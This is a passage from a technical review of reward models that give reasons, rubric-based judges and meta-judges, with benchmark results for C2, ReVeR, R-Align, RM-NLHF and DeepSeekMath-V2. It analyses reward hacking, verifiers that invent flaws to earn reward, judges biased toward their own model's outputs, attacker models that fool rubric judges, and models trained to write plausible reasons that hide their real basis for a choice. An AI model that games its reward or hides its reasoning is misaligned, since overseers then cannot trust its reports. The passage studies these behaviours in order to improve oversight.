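C2's gains over verdict-only training, 3.3 and 3.8 points, are several times the variation between runs. Qwen3's largest gain was on RM-Bench, from 81.3% to 87.8% accuracy. C2's judge also trained on almost three times as many examples, because each pair appeared without a rubric, with a helpful one and with a misleading one.

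Most of the gain comes from the contrast between helpful and misleading rubrics, and the extra examples don't seem to explain it. When Kawabata and Sugawara left out the misleading rubrics but kept the helpful ones, the average over three of the benchmarks fell from 64.5% to 60.9% for Tulu3, slightly below the 61.4% of the judge trained only on verdicts. For Qwen3 it fell from 83.5% to 80.7%, about a point above the verdict-only judge.

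Rejecting rubrics is most useful when many of them are bad. In a test with nine bad rubrics for every good one, the Qwen3 version of C2 was right in 70% of cases, against 52% for the judge trained only on verdicts. With nine good rubrics for every bad one, the Tulu3 version did slightly worse than the Tulu3 judge trained only on verdicts (51% against 53%), apparently because it rejected some good rubrics.

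### Useful rubrics and valid rubrics

All these methods assume that a useful rubric is a valid one. A rubric is useful if it leads a particular judge to the correct verdict. It is valid if it states what a good answer to the request should do. In the email example, where people prefer A, a rubric with a single criterion can have either property without the other:

| Criterion | Verdict it leads to | Useful | Valid |
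| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The email should have at most 80 words | A | Yes | Yes |
| Prefer the shorter reply | A | Yes | No |
| The email should be warm | B | No | Yes |
| The email should mention the weather | Tie | No | No |

The criterion "Prefer the shorter reply" would also favour an email containing only the word "No". But on this pair it receives the same reward as the real word limit, while the valid criterion about warmth receives none.

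Training on more pairs doesn't necessarily correct this, because the reward also depends on how well the judge applies each criterion. Suppose the shorter reply wins 80% of the pairs in which the user sets a word limit. A rubric that prefers the shorter reply then earns an average reward of 0.80. If the judge counts words so badly that a rubric checking the actual limit leads it to the correct verdict only 75% of the time, training favours the rubric that prefers shorter replies. Training would favour checking the limit if a script counted the words and raised that figure to 95%.

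*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the paper on ReVeR, gives an example in which a correct rubric leads to the wrong verdict. A user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. ReVeR and Rubric-ARM both write the correct rule. The preferred response has 16 p's and the other has 13. ReVeR's judge counts them with a program and chooses correctly, but Rubric-ARM's judge reads the text and chooses the wrong response in every run. In training, the rubric writer would have lost its reward for a correct rule because of that judge's error.

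#### What the rubric writer can see

A rubric writer with access to the responses can put the answer into the rubric. For the emails, it could write that the reply should "decline in about 70 words without apologising for its brevity". That describes email A, and any judge that follows it will pick A. Filtering by the label cannot remove such a rubric, because the rubric reliably produces the right verdict.

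The danger is greatest in the first stage of *OpenRubrics* and *Auto-Rubric as Reward*, where the writer knows both responses and the winner. C2's rubric writer sees both responses but not the label, so it can only encode its own guess. But in training, C2 uses the label to select the most persuasive of 16 such rubrics. The 16 included both a helpful and a misleading rubric for 98% of pairs with Tulu3 and 93% with Qwen3. If the same model can produce a rubric for either verdict on nearly every pair, a correct verdict is weak evidence that the criteria are sound.

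This may also explain why rubrics from Qwen3-32B raised the Tulu3 judge's accuracy from 35.8% to 59.2% on JudgeBench, which tests factual and logical correctness. A larger model that has seen both responses can work out which one is right and write criteria that favour it, and the smaller judge then only has to follow them. Such a rubric is useful, but it may convey only the larger model's verdict on those two responses, not a standard that applies to others. Applying it to new responses to the same prompt would show which it does.

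C2's own rubrics seem to help more than additional verdicts do. The system uses about 2.5 times as much text as a single verdict, but it beat majority voting over a matching number of verdicts by two to three points on RewardBench.

Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW write their rubrics from the prompt alone, so the rubrics cannot describe a particular winning response. But both learned to write rubrics from examples whose author had seen the responses. Such an example may contain a requirement that makes sense only given those responses, and a model that imitates the example without seeing the responses has to invent requirements.

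One rubric from Rubric-ARM contains an invented requirement. A user asks, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings", without giving an interest rate. The rubric requires the response to multiply "the given annual amount" by the number of years, although the user never mentioned an annual amount. One response asks for the missing details. The other assumes 3% interest and answers about $337,000, when the correct figure at that rate is about $291,000. Neither meets the requirement, and the judge chooses the miscalculation because it at least contains a number. The example doesn't prove that contrasting responses caused the error, since models also invent requirements without such training.

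### The label leaves the weights open

A correct verdict also says little about how much each criterion should count. In the sound evaluation of the emails, where B wins only on warmth, A wins overall whenever the weights $w$ satisfy

$$w_{\text{limit}} + w_{\text{refusal}} > w_{\text{warmth}}.$$

A rubric that ignores warmth meets this condition, and so does one in which warmth counts 1.9 times as much as each of the other criteria. Both receive the full reward, but they would lead to different verdicts on many other emails.

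More comparisons for the same prompt would narrow the range. For example, if people also preferred a warm 85-word email to an otherwise equal cold one of 75 words, warmth would have to outweigh the word limit. The training data rarely allow such comparisons. Liu and colleagues, for instance, keep only the best and worst of the ranked responses in one of their main sources.

Published systems therefore set the weights in other ways. RUBRIC-ARROW fixes them in advance, while Rubric-ARM lets the judge decide how to combine the criteria. ReVeR counts the hard rules a response satisfies and scales the average score for principles to stay below 1, so one more satisfied hard rule outweighs any difference in principles. This suits a strict word limit, but the developers chose it without using the preference labels.

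Jiang and colleagues describe a case in which an older reward model weighted its criteria badly. The model compared two explanations of the difference between birding and bird watching. Its judge identified one as inaccurate, but that explanation still won because it did well on criteria such as concision and neutral tone. Annotators could label which criterion decided their preference, and training could then use these labels to reward the weights separately from the verdict.

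### Measuring validity separately

ReVeR provides the most direct evidence that usefulness and validity can diverge, because its developers measured both while changing only the rubric writer. Two of them also worked on *OpenRubrics*, Rubric-ARM and RUBRIC-ARROW, but this time the team wanted a rubric writer that had never learned from contrasts between responses.

A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote each rubric from the instruction alone and scored the two responses separately. The label was used only afterwards, to discard rubrics under which the preferred response didn't score higher. About 73% of some 41,000 pairs passed. Two 4B models then learned to write rubrics and judge responses by training on the larger model's outputs. Filtering by the label still selects for useful rubrics, but it cannot put information about the winner into them.

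In a second stage, the researchers kept the judge fixed and trained the rubric writer with GRPO. A rubric received a reward of 1 if the preferred response scored higher and 0 for a tie or a wrong verdict. To measure validity, they compared the rubrics with the expert-written ones in *RubricBench*, using an F1 score for matching criteria.

| Measure | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
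| Average verdict accuracy, eleven test sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| F1 score against expert rubrics, chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| F1 score against expert rubrics, instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, chat | 48.2% | 37.8% |
| Hard rules as a share of criteria, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, chat | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

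The verdicts became slightly more accurate, while the rubrics agreed less with the experts' rubrics. The one-point gain in accuracy comes from a single training run and could be chance, but the decline in agreement is much larger. The expert criteria that disappeared included explicit demands, such as writing entirely in Spanish or using the rhyme scheme of a limerick. General qualities replaced many of them. On chat prompts, the share of criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%.

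The way the reward treats ties explains much of this change. Two responses often satisfy the same hard rules, and a tie earns no reward. Adding a principle scored from 0 to 100 almost always breaks the tie, and even breaking it at random earns half the reward on average. After training, the verdicts that depended on principles were right in only 49.5% of chat cases and 46.5% of instruction-following cases, no better than guessing. However, *RubricBench* is unusually hard. Across all the test sets, principles favoured the preferred response in 58% to 59% of the pairs that tied on hard rules.

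Some of the apparent loss of agreement may come from inconsistent automatic matching. For the prompt "how to drink water", the experts asked for a clear step-by-step structure. The matcher accepted "organized, coherent" and "easy to follow" from the earlier rubric but rejected "clear and organized" from the later one. This inconsistency cannot explain the shift from hard rules to principles, because the researchers counted that shift without the matcher.

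The same comparison also suggests that rewarding correct verdicts doesn't always make rubrics less like the experts'. Rubric-ARM, which was trained with this reward, has slightly higher F1 scores (23.6 on chat and 34.9 on instruction following) than Rubric-RM, which used only the filter (22.8 and 32.2). Rubric-ARM's rubrics cover fewer of the expert criteria, as ReVeR's do after GRPO, but they also contain fewer criteria that match no expert criterion. The starting point may matter, since ReVeR's rubrics were much closer to the experts' before GRPO and their scores had further to fall.

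A rubric's validity affects the verdict more on instruction-following prompts than on chat prompts. On instruction-following prompts, the GRPO-trained version of ReVeR chose correctly in 37.0% of cases when its rubric covered none of the expert criteria, 63.6% when it covered two and 72.0% when it covered three. On chat prompts, accuracy stayed between 45% and 58% however many criteria the rubric covered. A verdict label can therefore help identify valid criteria when the user makes explicit demands, but it helps little in open conversation, where developers most need a rubric.

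## Can another model check the reasons without a human reference?

If a dataset contains only preference labels, developers can still have another language model read each evaluation and judge whether its reasons are sound. R-Align's meta-judge does this by comparing the evaluation with a reference rationale. A meta-judge without a reference has only the prompt, the responses and the evaluation, so it must determine from these which reasons are true and which of them matter.

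A checker that needs no human reference could cover the 78% of RM-NLHF's training pairs that have no human critiques. It could also check evaluations of responses a policy has just written, which no annotator has seen. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that language models check judgments faster and on a larger scale than people, but describes the approach as still in its early stages.

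Developers can use the checker's score as a process reward or as a filter. *Leveraging LLMs as Meta-Judges* (2025) proposes a filter that keeps only judgments scoring above a threshold. People write a basic rubric for good judgments, GPT-4 expands it and weights its criteria, and several models then score each judgment.

### A test on 49 critiques

Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models on the 49 critiques they had labelled by hand for RM-NLHF. The table shows how often each model agreed with the hand labels when it judged a critique directly and when it compared the critique's core arguments with those of the annotators.

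| Checker | Judging the critique directly | Comparing it with human critiques |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% (36 of 49) | 92% (45 of 49) |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% (24 of 49) | 86% (42 of 49) |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% (13 of 49) | 73% (36 of 49) |

Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of Gemini's direct judgments runs from about 60% to 84%, so its true accuracy could be close to the lower end of the range with references. References helped the two smaller models in a net 18 and 23 cases, too many to attribute to chance.

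The comparison may also favour the method that uses human references. The researchers labelled critiques from a dataset that includes the annotators' own critiques. If they consulted those while labelling, a method that compares other critiques with them had an advantage. There is still good reason to expect human references to help, because they make the checker's task easier. A model needs knowledge of the history to judge a critique of two essays on the French Revolution directly. If it is given a human critique that names the errors, it only has to check whether the two critiques make the same points.

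GPT-4o mini's score of 27% is odd because guessing would do that badly only about once in a thousand tries. A likely explanation is that it approved nearly every critique and most of them were flawed. If 13 of the 49 critiques were sound, a model would score 27% by approving them all and 73%, Gemini's score, by rejecting them all. Wang and colleagues don't report how many were sound, so we can't tell how much skill Gemini's score reflects.

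If a checker approves everything, training on its score multiplied by the verdict reward is equivalent to training on the verdict alone, but uses more compute. If the checker tends to approve a certain kind of unsound critique, training makes that kind more common.

### Checking reported errors in proofs

Meta-judging has worked better in mathematics, where a reported error either exists or doesn't. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to read a proof, list its problems and score it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians had scored a sample of proofs on the same scale. At first, an analysis in the right format earned

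$$R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|,$$

where $s'$ is the verifier's score and $s$ the expert's. The verifier could therefore earn the full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. This is the weakness of verdict-only training in another setting.

To correct it, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's analyses as well, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It checks whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. It has no reference solution. The verifier's reward then became

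$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Suppose a proof skips a step and the experts scored it 0.5. A verifier that also scores it 0.5, but whose analysis lists a division by zero that never occurs, would have received a reward of 1 under the old scheme. If the meta-verifier scores that analysis 0, the verifier now receives a reward of 0.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, after the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Expert grades for the analyses before and after this training would be better evidence, but the paper reports none. Experts did grade the finished system's proofs, and those for the Putnam 2024 competition earned 118 of 120 points, but these grades don't isolate the effect of the meta-verifier.

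The researchers also used meta-verification to label new proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a problem, the system runs several meta-verifications and accepts the analysis if most of them confirm its findings.
3. If enough accepted analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no reported problem survives, the proof receives a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or out of the dataset.

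A calculation with hypothetical rates shows why the second step is necessary. If one analysis has a 20% chance of finding a subtle error, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 32 independent analyses will find it. But if each analysis also has a 5% chance of inventing an error, 81% of correct proofs will receive at least one false accusation. Adding analyses therefore catches more real errors but also produces more false ones, which the second step is needed to filter out. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgments, but they don't give a figure.

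It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to open-ended responses. A meta-verifier could reject the claim that email A's reason is "more convincing" when the two reasons are equally good. It would have more trouble with a critique that correctly notes a missing comma in B and prefers A for that reason. It would have to judge whether the comma matters, which is close to the original question of which email is better. The mathematical system also needed expert grades for its meta-verifier, so it still depends on human judgments of reasons, even though it doesn't need a reference for each new case.

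### DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model

DeepSeek-GRM has a checker that needs no human judgments of reasons. Liu and colleagues sample up to 32 evaluations of the same responses, each with its own criteria. Because some evaluations are poor, a second model, called a meta reward model, rates each one, and they add up the scores from only the better-rated half.

| Evaluations used | Average over reward-model benchmarks |
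| --- | --- |
| 8, all counted | 70.6 |
| 8, filtered | 72.0 |
| 32, all counted | 71.0 |
| 32, only the top-rated one counted | 71.5 |
| 32, top-rated half counted | 72.8 |

Filtering 8 evaluations with the meta reward model worked better than adding up the scores from all 32. But the meta reward model was trained on labels that record only whether an evaluation's scores picked the right response, so an evaluation that did so for a false reason was a positive example. The model therefore predicts whether a verdict is correct and doesn't check the reasons, although Liu and colleagues say it identifies whether the criteria and critique are correct.

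The meta reward model may even do this partly by judging the responses itself. The gain over plain voting with 32 evaluations was largest, at 2.8 points, on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses with checkable answers. A scalar reward model on the same base model scores 66.7 there, well above DeepSeek-GRM's 59.8 for a single evaluation. The meta reward model is also scalar, so some of the gain could come from its own scoring of the responses. Giving it the responses with the critiques shuffled would show how much it relies on the content of the critiques.

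### Checking and repairing the rubric

A meta-judge can also score a rubric before anyone uses it. Wang and Blanco (2026) fine-tune a rubric generator over several rounds with a meta-judge's scores as the reward. They report that the generator outperforms all baselines, whether judges compare two responses or rate one. A 14B version also writes better rubrics than a much larger proprietary model. These results are stronger evidence than a rise in the meta-judge's own scores, because the rubrics also had to work when a judge used them.

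*From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that criteria can make good sense but still produce unstable judgments or fail to separate good responses from bad ones, so reading a rubric isn't enough to tell whether it will work. *Rubricon* (2026) therefore bases its revisions on how draft rubrics score example responses, rather than on a model's self-critique alone. It keeps the drafts that best distinguish between responses, fills gaps in their coverage and removes misleading criteria.

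Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, developed this into a full audit. They study reusable rubrics, which apply to many prompts, and test four properties:

- **Structure.** Three models vote on whether each criterion covers a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the text, says concretely what earns a high or low score, and has a clear scope.
- **Reliability.** Different judges, repeated runs and paraphrased criteria should lead to similar scores.
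- **Preference fit.** The rubric should help a judge to predict which response people preferred.
- **Robustness.** It should be hard to earn a high score while violating what the criterion is for.

In the robustness test, an attacker model reads a criterion and writes a response meant to score well without deserving to. For the criterion "The email should refuse clearly", it might write "I must clearly decline" and end with "See you on Saturday!". A judge scores the response. Another model, which sees neither the attack strategy nor the score, decides whether the response is genuine. The verified fool rate is the share of attempts that receive a high score and turn out to be exploits.

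Roy and colleagues compared six ways of producing rubrics on four preference datasets, and none was best on every measure. High agreement between judges did not mean that a rubric was hard to exploit. Agreement among a panel of models may therefore not be enough to replace a human reference, because the same polished answer can mislead the whole panel.

They also tested two repairs. The first keeps a criterion only if the preferred response usually scores higher under it. It would drop brevity, for example, if brevity separated many pairs but the shorter response was preferred in only about half of them. This repair raised judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. The second rewrites criteria that attackers have exploited, for example by adding a clause about what not to reward, and accepts the new wording only if it lowers the fool rate without much loss of reliability. In the email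 example, the clause might exclude a refusal that a later sentence takes back. The second repair lowered the fool rate from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

More than a third of the attacks still succeeded. PReMISE needs preference pairs but no written reasons, so it suits the datasets most developers have. It finds general faults in a rubric but doesn't check whether a judge applied the rubric correctly to a particular pair.

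### Do judges go easier on their own model's writing?

If the checker and the reward model are the same model or close relatives, the checker may approve reasons because they resemble what it would have written. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias in judges that apply rubrics to responses. They took criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or a unit test for code, and counted how often each judge passed a response that had in fact failed. Their measure is the ratio

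$$\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}.$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the code benchmark, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, although 97% of its judgments there were correct. An accurate judge can have a high ratio if it rarely accepts other models' failed solutions, because relatively few mistakes about its own are then enough to raise the ratio. GPT-5's high ratio could be partly because a strong model's errors are hard to spot. When the researchers grouped the solutions by difficulty, the ratio fell. It was zero in the easiest group but still above 7 in the other three.

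The bias was much weaker for simple writing instructions, where only two judges had ratios clearly above 1. On HealthBench, whose medical criteria are more subjective, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain. A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias without removing it.

Pombal and colleagues' result is a reason to take the checker from another model family, although they didn't test meta-judges, and a model may find it harder to recognise its own critique than its own program. The survey of meta-judging, by contrast, describes a pipeline in which a single model writes responses, judges them and then judges its own judgments. DeepSeekMath-V2 also trains its verifier to do the meta-verification.

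### Who checks the checker?

A meta-judge uses the same kind of reasoning as the reward model, so its reasons may be unsound too. Adding a third model to check the meta-judge would leave the third model's own reasons unchecked.

The usual reply is that checking a specific claim can be easier than reaching an overall judgment. A model choosing between the two emails has to weigh length, warmth and clarity against each other, but it only has to count words to check the claim that B has 130. Shao and colleagues argue that reviewing a reported error in a proof is easier than finding one, and that language models learn to do it from fewer examples. If each level of checking is easier than the one below, errors can shrink from level to level.

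Whether another model can check the reasons depends on the task, and the evidence outside mathematics is mixed. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4o mini were no better than guessing when they judged critiques directly. In the self-preference study, judges that received one criterion at a time were slightly more biased than those that received the whole list. Pombal and colleagues suggest that a narrow question may make it easier to explain away a failure. Rao and Callison-Burch had also found that judging criteria separately doesn't generally make judges more accurate. A narrow question helps if the answer is a matter of fact, but answering "Is this the main reason to prefer A?" requires a broader judgment.

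Developers can also end the regress with a sample of human judgments. If they know how often the meta-judge errs, they don't need another checker for every case. To estimate an accuracy of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, they would need human labels for about 250 rationales, five times as many as in the RM-NLHF test. They would need to update the estimate during training, because a fixed checker can lose accuracy as the reward model's critiques change, which happened with the offline version of MetaRM.

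### Reasons that only look sound

Rewarding a model for its stated reasons may also teach it to write reasons that pass inspection, whether or not they affected its choice. Its evaluations would then look better, but readers would learn less from them about how it chose.

Suppose a model that always picks the shorter email writes eight evaluations of the two emails. All eight correctly choose A. Four give the real reason, that A is shorter, and the other four cite the word limit. A checker rejects the first four as superficial and passes the rest, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 respectively. Training then makes the model less likely to give length as its reason, but doesn't discourage it from picking the shorter email, because both groups reached the same verdict.

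The repeated critiques in RM-NLHF and the less informative reasoning reported in *CRoS* suggest the concern is realistic. In both cases, the text changed to suit the measure and became less useful to a reader, though neither case shows a model concealing a bias.

A reward can also encourage a model to admit flaws in its work. DeepSeekMath-V2's proof generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Before it was trained to assess accurately, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gives the proof a weight of 0.76 and the self-assessment a weight of 0.24. If the proof scores zero, the generator earns up to 0.24 for admitting this and nothing for claiming the proof is perfect. This works because the verifier scores the proof independently. When a reward model admits to preferring short emails, a checker has no comparable score to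 test the admission against.

Wang and colleagues point out that RM-NLHF's process reward depends only on the visible critiques, not on the full reasoning that leads up to them. The model isn't rewarded for making its hidden reasoning look sound, so developers who read that reasoning might still find an admission such as "A is shorter, so A". Rewarding the hidden reasoning for looking sound as well would encourage the model to leave out such admissions where they are most likely to survive.

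The separation is incomplete, however, because GRPO reinforces an output as a whole. A reward for a good critique also reinforces the hidden reasoning before it, even if that reasoning takes a shortcut and then makes up a plausible justification. Hidden reasoning may also be an incomplete account of how the model reached its verdict. STEP-GRM runs without hidden reasoning, so the visible evaluation is the only text to read, and training rewards it directly.

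## Does supervising the reasons produce better-trained language models?

A policy usually receives only the reward model's score or preference, so sounder reasons help it only if they improve those rewards. The R-Align, RationaleRM, RM-NLHF, C2 and STEP-GRM papers all test this by training policies. In each paper, the best policy trained with the new method outperformed, on average, those trained with the baseline reward models. But only the first three papers compare reward models that differ only in the reward used to train them.

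### Why accuracy on a benchmark can mislead

A benchmark tests a judge on existing responses, while a policy in training keeps writing new ones and learns to repeat what the judge rewards. Suppose two judges each choose the better email in 80% of a benchmark's pairs. The first judge's errors are random, so they add noise to the rewards but give the policy no consistent pattern to exploit. The second judge's errors all occur because it always prefers an email that flatters the host. In training, the few emails with flattery win, GRPO makes flattery more probable, and soon every email contains it, even though the bias misled the judge on only a fifth of the benchmark's pairs.

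*RewardBench 2* (2025) describes high benchmark accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for training a policy with reinforcement learning. This accuracy better predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) likewise found that a reward model with a higher RewardBench score doesn't necessarily produce a policy with a higher Arena-Hard score, and that how easily the policy can exploit the reward model matters more. Its policy learned to write longer responses when trained with a 7B reward model, but response length stayed much more stable with a 72B model.

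Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in training and some help. Measures that account for these differences usually predicted policy quality better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

Writing reasons may make a judge harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies with small judges that either reasoned first or gave their judgment directly, then used a much larger model to grade the policies. All the policies eventually earned very high rewards from their own judges, but the larger model's grades became very low for those trained with non-reasoning judges. Policies trained with reasoning judges reached a higher peak and then declined less. The experiment did not vary how sound the judges' reasons were,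 so it leaves open whether sounder reasons would have prevented the decline.

### Two judges with similar accuracy

Lai and colleagues trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differs by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. For each prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a fixed one from another model. The policy earned 1 if its response won and −1 if it lost. It also earned −1 if its response was longer than the fixed one by more than a limit of 40% to 60%, depending on the fixed response's length.

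Rewards rose steadily with both judges. On separate tests, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Judges with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in their value for training. Lai and colleagues conclude that unsound reasons directly cause the deterioration, but the two judges also differ in size and training, and the paper doesn't identify what the policy learned to exploit. Ever longer responses are an unlikely explanation because response length was limited.

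### Policies trained with R-Align

Lai and colleagues' other experiment is better controlled because it compares judges of the same size before training, after verdict-only training and after R-Align. The policy was again Qwen3-8B. The table groups the eight tests by how they are graded and gives group averages calculated from the published scores. Five tests have checkable answers and cover mathematics, science, code and precise instructions. Language models grade the other three, which cover chat and general requests.

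| Judge used to train the policy | Checkable answers | Graded by language models | All eight tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 57.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 57.2 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict-only | 53.7 | 64.1 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 55.4 | 66.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 56.0 | 64.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict-only | 55.8 | 65.2 | 59.4 |
| 14B, R-Align | 57.0 | 69.5 | 61.7 |

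R-Align beat verdict-only training by about two points at both judge sizes. Of the 16 comparisons, it won 12, lost three and tied one. Its worst result was on IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. The policy trained with the 8B R-Align judge scored 26.9, compared with 30.3 for the policy trained with the verdict-only judge and 32.0 before any policy training.

No judge improved the policy's average on the tests with checkable answers. Lai and colleagues attribute this to a familiar trade-off in which training on human preferences improves general conversation but weakens specialised skills. R-Align made the drop smaller than verdict-only training did, but at 8B the drop was smallest with the untrained judge.

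Training the judge only on verdicts did little to improve the policy at either size. It made the 8B judge much more accurate on RewardBench 2, but the policy's average score was half a point lower than with the untrained judge.

### Does fidelity predict policy quality?

Lai and colleagues also report how strongly a judge's accuracy and fidelity score correlate with the average score of its policy. The fidelity score, which counts only correct verdicts with sound reasons, correlates much more strongly. Their calculation appears to include RRM-32B as well as the six judges in the table. The last two columns below give the correlations without RRM-32B, calculated from the published averages.

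| Benchmark | Accuracy, reported | Fidelity, reported | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Much of the contrast comes from RRM-32B, which had ordinary accuracy but low fidelity and a bad policy. Fidelity still correlates better without it, but six judges are too few to establish the difference. The correlation also doesn't explain why verdict-only training lowered the 14B judge's fidelity score but slightly raised its policy's average. Fidelity may help identify a very bad judge, but there is less evidence that it can rank similar ones.

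### Policies trained with RationaleRM and RM-NLHF

Wang and colleagues, who developed RationaleRM, trained a 30-billion-parameter policy with either their judge or a verdict-only judge of the same size. The table shows the Arena-Hard v2 scores, with the published confidence intervals in brackets.

| Policy | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% (11.0–13.9) | 41.1% (38.8–43.3) |
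| With the verdict-only judge | 19.1% (17.5–20.9) | 62.0% (60.3–63.6) |
| With RationaleRM | 21.2% (19.6–23.4) | 69.1% (67.5–71.0) |

The intervals overlap for hard prompts but are far apart for creative writing. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain constraints, such as a word limit or a required element, and that a judge trained only on verdicts is less likely to penalize a policy for ignoring them.

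The large gain in creative writing is somewhat surprising, because RationaleRM's reasons there matched human ones barely more often than the untrained model's did. But verdict-only training had made the reasons clearly worse, so some of the seven-point difference may reflect that damage. Training a policy with the untrained judge would have helped measure how much.

The other Wang and colleagues trained a 7B policy for 100 steps with RM-NLHF and another with a verdict-only judge, then had four language models compare the policies' answers on Arena-Hard v2. The RM-NLHF policy won 52.3% of the comparisons on average, lost 39.4% and tied the rest. It also wrote shorter responses, so a preference for long answers cannot explain its lead.

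The size of that lead depends heavily on which model graded the answers. It was 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as the grader and 17 with GPT-5.1, but only between five and six with Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5. The same policy scored higher with all four graders, but the average of 13 points is a rough estimate of its lead.

### Choosing among finished responses

A judge can also improve a model's output without training the model, by choosing the best of several responses. Wang and colleagues tested this with RM-NLHF on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems whose answers a script can check. The table shows how often the chosen program was correct.

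| Programs to choose from | Verdict-only judge | RM-NLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| 4 | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| 8 | 75.0% | 86.0% |

The verdict-only judge did slightly worse than picking a program at random, and having more programs to choose from didn't help. RM-NLHF chose better as the number of programs grew. This is some of the clearest evidence for supervising reasons, because no language model graded the result. But the advantage was much smaller on other tasks. With eight responses, RM-NLHF led by 1.6 points on the mathematics test MATH-500 and by 0.3 points on Arena-Hard v2. On Arena-Hard v2, the verdict-only judge was slightly ahead with two or four responses.

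Another experiment used the critiques to revise responses. RM-NLHF selected the two best responses, each judge critiqued them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new response guided only by that judge's critiques. On HumanEval+, 87.2% of the new programs were correct with RM-NLHF's critiques, compared with 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's. Good reasons matter more here than in ordinary policy training because the critiques determine what Gemini changes.

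### Policies trained with C2 and STEP-GRM

Kawabata and Sugawara had a judge choose among eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts and trained the policy with DPO on the resulting preference pairs. They compared C2 with a reasoning judge trained on verdicts and format. The table shows the policies' win rates, and the AlpacaEval rates are length-controlled.

| Policy and benchmark | Before training | With the verdict-trained judge | With C2 |
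| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 12.8% | 19.0% | 25.0% |
| Tulu3-8B-SFT, Arena-Hard | 13.3% | 21.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 37.4% | 38.2% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 70.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% |

C2 did better in all four cases, by 2.7 to 6.0 points. Kawabata and Sugawara suspect that the gains were smaller for Qwen3 because its responses varied less, leaving the judge less to choose from. The comparison tests the whole system, including a separate rubric writer, more training examples and more computation per verdict. It also provides little evidence on whether sound reasons help, since C2 rewards rubrics for leading to correct verdicts.

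Chen and colleagues used DPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with preferences from STEP-GRM and several other sources. They measured policy quality by averaging one win rate on Arena-Hard and two on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the preferences | Policy quality |
| --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 40.3 |
| ArmoRM, a scalar model | 42.2 |
| STEP-GRM, 4B | 46.9 |
| Skywork, a scalar model | 47.1 |
| RubricRM, a rubric-based model | 47.1 |
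| STEP-GRM, 8B | 48.8 |

The 8B version of STEP-GRM produced the best policy, but the 4B version did no better than Skywork or RubricRM. The experiment doesn't include a version of STEP-GRM trained only on final verdicts, so it can't show whether supervising the criteria and criterion verdicts caused the gain. The base model, training data or rubric format could also explain it.

In this experiment too, a reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of policy quality. ArmoRM and the 4B version of STEP-GRM average 79.1% and 79.7% on reward-model benchmarks, but the policies trained with them score almost five points apart.

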